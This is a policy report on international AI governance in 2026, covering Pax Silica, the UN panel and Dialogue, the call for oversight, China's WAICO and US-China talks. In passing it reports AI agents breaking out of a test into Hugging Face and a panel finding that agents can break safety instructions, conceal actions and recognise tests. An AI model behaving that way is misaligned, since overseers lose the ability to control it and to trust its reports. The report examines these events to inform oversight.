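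The new partners made the group much stronger. The members and Taiwan now host ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, the three companies on which advanced AI chips depend, so together they could in principle deny those chips to almost anyone. But critics have called the group unfocused and too centred on the United States, according to Bean, and have complained that it excludes important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Carney may have endorsed American leadership at Évian, but Canada was not in the main American-led group on AI.

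Thirty-five countries, including the United States and some that do not belong to Pax Silica, also signed a joint statement on AI at the June summit. This is the closest the initiative has come to a shared position on AI regulation. The signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country could honour that commitment and still require tests for a few catastrophic dangers, but signing the statement does not oblige it to do so.

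### A small budget

In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows US agencies, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of the sum Congress had approved or the department had paid out.

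The most concrete project is a system for tracking sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. It would check the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals, and move qualifying shipments through customs faster. Over the summer, the department invited bids for up to three awards, each worth at most $50 million. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had received one. The official listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, which may be only a clerical problem.

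Even if the department spends the full $250 million, the sum is small for this industry. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend about that much on infrastructure every three hours in 2026. Participants at a Brookings forum in July also thought the budget too small for the group's ambitions, though they expected more money to come from the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip production.

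Participants at the same forum said that many signatories were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Members probably want this from the group more than they want money.

### Why Britain and India joined

Britain was a founding signatory of the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Its government wants "leverage" over supply chains, and a group that discusses who supplies what is a sensible place to seek it. Britain also gave up little by signing, because the declaration is non-binding.

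Britain's membership in Pax Silica did not exempt it from the June export controls. The group had not promised its members access to models, so the United States broke no commitment to it. Still, if the oldest members could lose access overnight, belonging to a US-led coalition does not guarantee access.

India was not a founding member. It joined in February 2026, in the week of its own AI summit and while its relations with Washington were improving. It probably wanted chips and investment, because it has far less computing power than it needs. After the previous administration's export rules had given it second-tier status, it probably also valued membership in an American technology group for its own sake.

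At one signing ceremony, Helberg said "we say no to weaponized dependency", according to the Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He was referring to overly concentrated supply chains and countries that use them for blackmail. In June, Europeans made much the same complaint about American AI models. The group did give India an opportunity to ask about continued access, and India's delegation obtained its oral assurance on the sidelines of that month's Pax Silica summit.

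### The accord of November 2026

On November 15, some members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), described a pact among nine governments, but the State Department lists ten. The first reports most likely left out Singapore, the only one of the ten not named in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, which draws on the same Financial Times story.

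The accord is part of Pax Silica, not a separate alliance. Helberg convened the signing at a retreat for the group's founders, and all ten signatories are members of the group. He expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. On November 25, a Chinese state newspaper still reported ten signatories.

According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories also want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets, and they propose five working groups,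 on pro-innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The last group's name refers to "SI security" because American officials now say "super intelligence" where most people would say AI.

The declaration does not name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" overstates a plan to form working groups, but exclusion is part of the purpose, because the signatories want to keep sensitive technology from actors they consider hostile.

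Less than a week separated this declaration from the one in Paris, and both concerned advanced AI.

| | Paris declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 9, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |
| Host | France | United States |
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United States |
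| Main concern | Dangerous behaviour and misuse of frontier models | Theft, disruption and hostile control of AI technology and infrastructure |
| Next step | A common framework for evaluating models | Five working groups |

Only Britain and Japan signed both Pax Silica, the accord on protecting supply chains, and the accord on testing models. The United States and India joined only Pax Silica, while Canada and France joined only the testing accord. Pax Silica membership is therefore an unreliable guide to which countries support common guardrails, even among the most important ones.

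### Secure supply and safe models

Some of Pax Silica's work could make frontier AI safer. Protecting sensitive software is a safeguard because a thief who stole a model's trained parameters could run it without the developer's filters. Control over chips could also become a way to enforce an agreement, since developers need enormous numbers of them to train a frontier model.

The signatories have agreed to protect AI technology from outsiders, but this does not limit what they may build themselves. A company that protects its technology well can still release a dangerous model. In the State Department's account of the San Francisco Declaration, the signatories do not promise to test models before release, report their failures or withhold models that fail.

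The members also regulate AI in very different ways, from the EU's binding AI Act to India's mostly voluntary approach. They can belong to the same group because membership does not require them to resolve these differences. If Washington made common safety rules a condition of membership, it would have to reopen an issue that the June statement had settled in favour of growth.

Pax Silica could still provide a starting point for the coalition that Amodei described. It includes the countries that make advanced chips and excludes China, so it already covers much of his proposal on trade. Its members have not agreed on terms for access to models or on common tests for their dangers. The proposed working group on security and resilience could take up testing, but the group on pro-innovation policy might resist any requirement that slows a model's release.

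## The United Nations panel, the Global Dialogue and the call for an oversight body

Unlike Pax Silica, whose partners Washington chose, the United Nations counts among its 193 member states the United States, China and nearly every country that either might leave out. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, passed resolution 79/325, which created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. A panel of scientists assesses evidence, and governments meet in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss how to respond to it.

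### Who takes part and for how long

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The UN secretary-general invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve as individuals, not as government delegates, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Tanner and colleagues report that the members come from all five UN regions, after a selection process that covered 140 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

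The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States, Britain and India all let it pass. The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Britain and India did not oppose the panel, but American diplomats objected that it went beyond the UN's proper role.

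The Dialogue is open to every member state. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not authorised any later session, and unless it does, the panel will continue after the Dialogue it is supposed to inform has ended.

The two bodies are also poorly connected. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain that the scientists and the diplomats work separately. The panel presented its report in Geneva, but no formal procedure requires governments to respond to it. The co-leads want one in place before the New York session.

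### What the panel found about risk and control

In its first report, published in July, the panel said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. It found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, agents could handle tasks three to eight times as large after a year, so an annual report will always lag well behind the newest systems.

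The panel planned to publish shorter briefs between reports, on subjects such as the environment and child safety. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the panel devoted its first brief to that incident instead. The panel published the brief on September 21, along with a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

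The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it do so. According to Bengio, a real system met all three conditions for the first time that summer.

The most obvious lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected in OpenAI's test, but the panel was more worried about training. It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. A common rule on sealing tests would fix the problem if the only fault was a badly sealed test, as Anthropic argued about its own incidents. But if the fault lies in how developers train agents, a model could pass its tests by recognising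 them and still misbehave after release.

The evidence for the first lesson is more direct. The panel cannot demand a company's internal records, and it supported its conclusion about training partly with wider research on similar behaviour. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents, which seems right, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

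The co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they think doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That restraint is sensible, but it was already under strain by September. The brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term usually applied to war and peace. Two days after the brief's release, Bengio told the Security Council that the world needed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and international agreements on making AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio is free to hold such views, but a government that dislikes them may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's evidence.

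### Doubts about the panel's independence

Critics questioned the panel's independence from the start. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a Tech Policy Press article whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

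These ties seem unlikely to have led to leniency, since the September brief treats OpenAI's test as a warning to the world. But they could affect which dangers a panel studies first, because some of the donors who backed AI companies early also worry a great deal about losing control of AI. Nothing published so far shows that this happened, and the Hugging Face breach was an obvious subject for any panel on AI. Still, the panel can only persuade governments, so even a conflict of interest that changed none of its findings could do real damage to its influence.

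### Geneva and the split over priorities

The Dialogue's first session took place on July 6 and 7. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Finlay counts 170 countries, which is probably closer to actual attendance. Discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

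Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global system of governance, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Her speech was a modest contribution from the leading AI power, but the US government did take part, five months after voting against the panel.

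The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in consultations over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

These rankings are not a representative poll, because people chose whether to write in. Governments that put capacity first may also care about safety, and transparency and human oversight scored highly overall. Still, the split is a serious problem for anyone who wants a worldwide safety rule. Researchers and campaigners can ask for one, but only governments can adopt it, and most have no frontier developer to regulate. A testing requirement would bring them little visible benefit, while a shortage of computing power and trained staff is already holding back their hospitals and companies.

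An offer that combines safety with capacity would therefore have a better chance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, richer states could pay for computing power and testing centres in countries that agree to report incidents and honour common standards. Some of that spending, such as money for testing centres, would serve both aims.

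The same split helps explain why the American message appeals to some governments. Those that came to Geneva seeking computing power may well prefer an offer of American chips and models to warnings about catastrophic risk, even after the June export controls.

### The appeal of September 2026

On September 21, the day the panel published its brief, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for stronger oversight. They had gathered support informally. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's Mark Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes of Støre's text message.

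The original text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
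- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

At launch, the list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Some reports gave 21 or 22 countries, probably because they counted the Commission or the second Finnish signature as a separate country.

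The signatories include Australia, Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. At least six of the 20 countries belong to Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, but still asked for controls that the US government opposes. They include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML.

Neither Britain nor India signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, confirmed the next day that the United States, China, France and Japan had not signed either. Most of the countries asking for mandatory tests did not have companies that would have to take them.

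Britain may have wanted to avoid committing itself. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker an agreement through the G20. Britain does not seem to have objected to the appeal's aims. On November 12 it signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Norway, one of the appeal's two sponsors. The two governments plan to share practices on testing and look for ways their international initiatives can support each other, though the statement creates no legal obligations.

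India's decision not to sign is harder to explain. The BRICS texts it endorsed that year put the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the appeal calls for the wider access to expertise that India has long wanted. BRICS membership was no obstacle, since South Africa and the Emirates signed. India may have objected to mandatory testing, which fits badly with its light regulation at home. It may also not have wanted to annoy Washington so soon after receiving an oral assurance on access to American models.

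### What the proposed institution could do

The leaders want an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc describes the second task as verifying compliance, but the leaders' wording is weaker, because an institution could enable verification by developing methods or training inspectors and leave the inspections to others. The leaders did not propose that it license models, stop a release or punish anyone. They said UN members should explore creating it, but did not specify that it should be part of the UN.

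The leaders address their call for mandatory testing to companies, but a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors, or even for itself if it later changes its mind. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass one.

Carney proposed a somewhat different organisation, a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board brings together the authorities of major economies and relies on them to carry out its recommendations. If he wants something similar for AI, it would be easier to create than a treaty organisation with universal membership, but most countries would have no seat.

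Campaigners wanted much more. In *Statement*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to require licences before companies develop or release advanced systems, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that don't comply from its market. He also called for a halt to AI that improves itself. Some of these measures go too far for most governments, but he was right that countries can act without waiting for a new institution. The appeal's signatories include Canada, Australia and several of the EU's largest economies, and American companies would be reluctant to lose those customers.

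### How Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump responded to the general push for oversight the next day in his speech to the General Assembly. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle growth and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change.

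Relying on the Justice Department means acting mainly after harm has occurred, whereas the appeal's signatories want to find dangerous models before they are released. Trump objected to sharing control with other governments. He was clearly not opposed to government control itself, since his administration had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models three months earlier.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The September appeal is vague about enforcement, but it does call for independent evaluators and for governments to share incident reports.

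China's response was more favorable. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework. Beijing risks very little by taking this position while Washington refuses, because no such oversight is likely to begin. China's willingness to let foreign experts examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a better test of its support. Its stated position does not commit it to such an examination, and it did not sign the appeal.

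American companies publicly disagreed with their president. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were heading to the UN to ask for oversight. They spoke to the Security Council on September 23. Altman asked for rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. In June, Amodei had reportedly wanted a coalition that kept China out of the chip trade. He now proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

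The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on all member states. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it cannot force a rule on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

### The case for a UN role

Universal membership gives the UN a kind of legitimacy that a US-led coalition lacks, because every state could help write the rules. In the Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 정 (2026) reports that Guterres compared AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger. Guterres proposed a multilateral system for managing AI risk, with independent oversight.

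The comparison also shows how little power the UN has over AI. The Cold War's most important limits on nuclear weapons came largely from talks between the two superpowers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own inspectors, while the AI panel and the Dialogue have no inspectors, no right to examine a model and no power to impose penalties. Guterres can ask leading countries to share information about new risks, but he cannot require them to.

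Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would be difficult because the developer would normally learn about it first, then perhaps its home government. An institution without access to models would have to wait for the developer or the government to report it, and both might have reasons to delay. Görgen notes that OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of two American government agencies in the middle of the year. An international body that relies on voluntary reports would be unlikely to learn of such an incident sooner.

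The sceptics at the Brookings forum in July therefore had a point when they doubted that the September General Assembly would produce anything substantive unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem. One of them thought the UN could be most useful by coordinating existing institutions rather than building new frameworks.

That role is smaller than the one the September signatories had in mind, but it would be worth having. The UN could get states to agree on what counts as a serious incident and run a warning channel that reaches countries outside any alliance. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest that the UN also compile a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and set up a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part. None of this requires Washington to give up control over its companies, though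 a warning system would work badly if American developers stayed out.

The first major follow-up, the Paris declaration of November 9, moved further away from a UN institution. It cites the September appeal, but only five of the appeal's 20 countries signed the declaration. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands leaves oversight to "competent national authorities" and does not mention creating an international institution to set standards or verify compliance.

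## China's cooperation organisation and the talks between Trump and Xi

The leaders who launched the September appeal asked UN members to explore creating an international institution. China had founded one outside the UN two months earlier and was also discussing AI directly with the United States.

### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on July 26, 2025, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim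 economies. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit.

On July 16, 2026, 29 states, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters there. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that the founders include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Five more states, including Iran and Vietnam, sent representatives to sign on July 31, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

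WAICO had 37 members by early August, all listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and China alone makes up a large part of that.

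China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. According to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), he also promised to keep working to bring the organisation into operation, so it was evidently not running yet.

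### What the members agreed to do

According to SESEC's account of the agreement, a Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states as observers. WAICO's priorities are helping developing countries build the skills and technology to use AI, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

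Much of this resembles what India offered at its New Delhi summit. At the July conference, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, much like the Indian summit's Global AI Impact Commons.

Safety is one of WAICO's aims. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a wish to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC mentions reducing risks. But neither these two sources nor RCC mentions any duty to test models before release, report incidents, withhold a dangerous model or admit inspectors. The Chinese government would have had good reason to publicise such a duty, so the agreement very probably doesn't contain one. WAICO rests on a treaty, unlike the New Delhi Declaration, but its members seem to have promised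 about as little on frontier safety.

The Council might adopt safety rules later, but none of the three accounts explains its powers or voting rules, which would determine whether the safety rules could bind a member that objected.

WAICO's work on technical standards could have practical effects sooner. If members require the AI systems they buy to meet a common standard that Chinese companies helped to write, Chinese products will already meet it and competitors will have to adapt theirs. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

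Support for open-source AI is more directly relevant to safety, because developers can do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. An organisation that spreads these models to dozens of countries would be a sensible place to test them together, but the priorities SESEC lists do not include joint testing.

### Why India stayed out

India, Britain and the United States are not on SESEC's list of members. The Indian government does not appear to have given a reason.

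Rivalry with China is the most likely reason India did not join WAICO. India had spent the previous months presenting itself as a leader of developing countries on AI, and in WAICO it would have been one member of a body based in Shanghai. Pakistan, with which India has fought several wars, was a founding member. India had also received its oral assurance about American models only three weeks before the signing, and may not have wanted to risk losing it.

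Membership of Pax Silica, the American-led group, did not rule out joining WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. India acknowledged China's AI conference in the document it issued as chair of the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in May. It seems to accept China as a partner in a group where both have long been members, but not as the host of a new one.

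### A seat at the table or a display of influence

Xi presented WAICO as a response to a call from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and gave the idea some support. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

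This fairly describes what many members lacked. None belongs to the G7, and few belong to Pax Silica. WAICO also promises the capacity-building that governments had put first in the UN's consultations. Joining has not stopped members from seeking safety rules elsewhere. Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal for mandatory testing.

Critics see WAICO as a means of spreading Chinese influence. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad, and notes that most members have limited technology of their own. They would therefore depend on China for much of what the organisation offers. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, an analysis of US and Chinese AI strategies in 2025, suggests that Beijing saw a gap to fill in the "America First" era.

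The same analysis found that Washington had similar goals. Both governments wanted to spread their own AI abroad and promote open-source models, and both treated safety as a legitimate but secondary concern. The main difference was that the United States planned to favour countries willing to align their export controls with its own, whereas China said its organisation was open to anyone.

Both views of WAICO can be right, because a poor country may gain from training and cheap models even if China provides them to gain influence. It is too early to judge which matters more. It would be good evidence that China is sharing power if the Council rejected a standard China wanted, or if China funded data centres that other members controlled.

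### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States is not a member of WAICO, so the organisation cannot make rules for both leading AI powers. Such rules would have to come from talks between the two countries, which began under President Joe Biden. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of the AI dialogue took place after Trump returned to office in 2025.

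The two presidents revived the idea in 2026, but produced little that other governments could read.

| Occasion | Outcome on AI | Joint text on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments | None known |
| G20 finance meeting in Asheville, reported September 2 | US and Chinese officials had a few limited conversations | None known |
| Washington, planned for September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI | None known |
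| APEC summit in Shenzhen, reported November 19 | Trump and Xi set out different positions | None known |

Trump said after the Beijing visit that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that they had agreed to launch talks between governments. When Fudan University's account appeared on May 25, neither side had fully disclosed the arrangements or the agenda.

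Bessent, who was to represent the United States in the dialogue, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Non-state actors here means groups such as terrorists and criminals. According to the Fudan analysis, this focus moved the discussion away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could agree on.

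It also did not address harm done by models that have not been stolen. That danger became obvious two months later, in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No terrorist or criminal had stolen them, so a protocol against theft would not have prevented the incident.

Bessent also said the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". This sounds more like American leadership than a protocol negotiated between equals, and Beijing is unlikely to accept it on those terms.

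By September the talks had made little public progress. In IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said he had had only limited conversations with the Chinese delegation in Asheville because his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, was absent. He also said it "behoves all of us to put up guardrails, to have close communication". IANS noted that he did not specify the guardrails or say whether the talks would cover export controls, safety standards or access to models.

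Bessent pointed to the September meeting in Washington as the place for fuller talks, but neither government appears to have published an AI agreement from it. After four months of official interest, the two governments' only clear shared commitment was still to hold talks.

### What Trump said at APEC

News reports differ on an important word in Trump's Shenzhen speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

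The two versions imply different policies. A president who opposes "globalist" regulation could still support a strict American law or a narrow agreement with China, but one who opposes "robust" regulation would presumably reject the strict law.

Only a transcript or recording could settle which word Trump used, but "globalist" seems more likely. Hürriyet gives the longer quotation, and Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN in September. "Globalist" also fits better with his remark earlier in November that he didn't mind guardrails. "Robust" is usually praise, so it would be an odd word for a critic of regulation.

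Even on that reading, Trump kept wide discretion, because he also rejected "anything to control and stifle" AI, which could describe almost any rule he disliked. In the same speech, he said AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them. He seems to want the United States to decide for itself what counts as careful management, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models.

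Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His position is easier for other governments to support, but it does not specify what a developer must do, and nearly every AI company would say that it already keeps its models under human control. China could give the principle some force by committing its developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, or by letting foreign experts observe a test.

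### Why rivals might agree on something narrow

A contact line for AI incidents would be useful to two governments that distrust each other. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington explaining what had happened could prevent retaliation without revealing how the model was trained or helping China build a better one.

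Such a line also requires less of the two sides than a joint slowdown would. In the earlier illustration of two states choosing between careful and fast development, restraint made sense for a state only if it thought the other was likely to be careful too. But a government can benefit from an incident warning even if both sides are developing AI as fast as they can.

The United States can seek talks with China about accidents while restricting what it may buy, because chips, unlike those talks, help the buyer compete. Around the Beijing meeting, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip. The rules gave the US government a share of the revenue. They also required the chips to pass through the United States for testing,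 which made China worry about tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by the time of Fudan University's account.

Trump said China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan analysis puts more of the blame on the American conditions, but also says China is unlikely to build critical systems on a supply it considers insecure. Both governments were therefore limiting their dependence on each other while planning to cooperate.

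The nuclear statement of November 2024 shows that this combination is possible, because American controls on advanced chips were already in force. But a narrow agreement can fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. An AI contact line would have the same weakness, and a government might also delay reporting an accident that exposed a secret project.

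Bessent's protocol on non-state actors would be harder to agree on than a contact line. Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model, so keeping powerful models from criminals would eventually mean limiting open-weight releases, and both governments have promoted such models. The American action plan of 2025 left developers to decide whether to release them. China would lose more from a limit because cheap open models are a large part of what it offers other countries.

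Wider limits on development would be harder still. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was "substantially behind". Fudan University counters with Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. That ranking doesn't measure every ability that matters for security, but if the gap is closing, Bessent's reason for talking becomes weaker. A small gap may also make limits harder to agree on, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, two nearly equal states both race unless they are sufficiently afraid of losing control.

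### China's proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable, and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export. Under the Chinese draft, an Indian company could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need permission to install it on servers in India.

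That permission matters to any country that wants AI sovereignty, because Beijing would decide who may run its most sensitive models locally, where no foreign government can cut off access.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. These exceptions protect China's appeal to WAICO members, but they also limit how much the controls can improve safety, because a dangerous open-weight model that was already public would remain available to everyone.

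Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The controls were still a proposal in October and, like the American ones, are unilateral. Other WAICO members do not appear to have had a formal say, even though the organisation is supposed to widen their access to AI.

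### Whether a two-power deal would help everyone else

A safety agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development without waiting for 190 other governments to agree. If it made a serious accident less likely, people everywhere would benefit.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves and then opened it to other states, and more than 100 signed. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout far beyond the countries that carried them out. States that took no part in the negotiations benefited because the three powers had agreed to limit their own behaviour.

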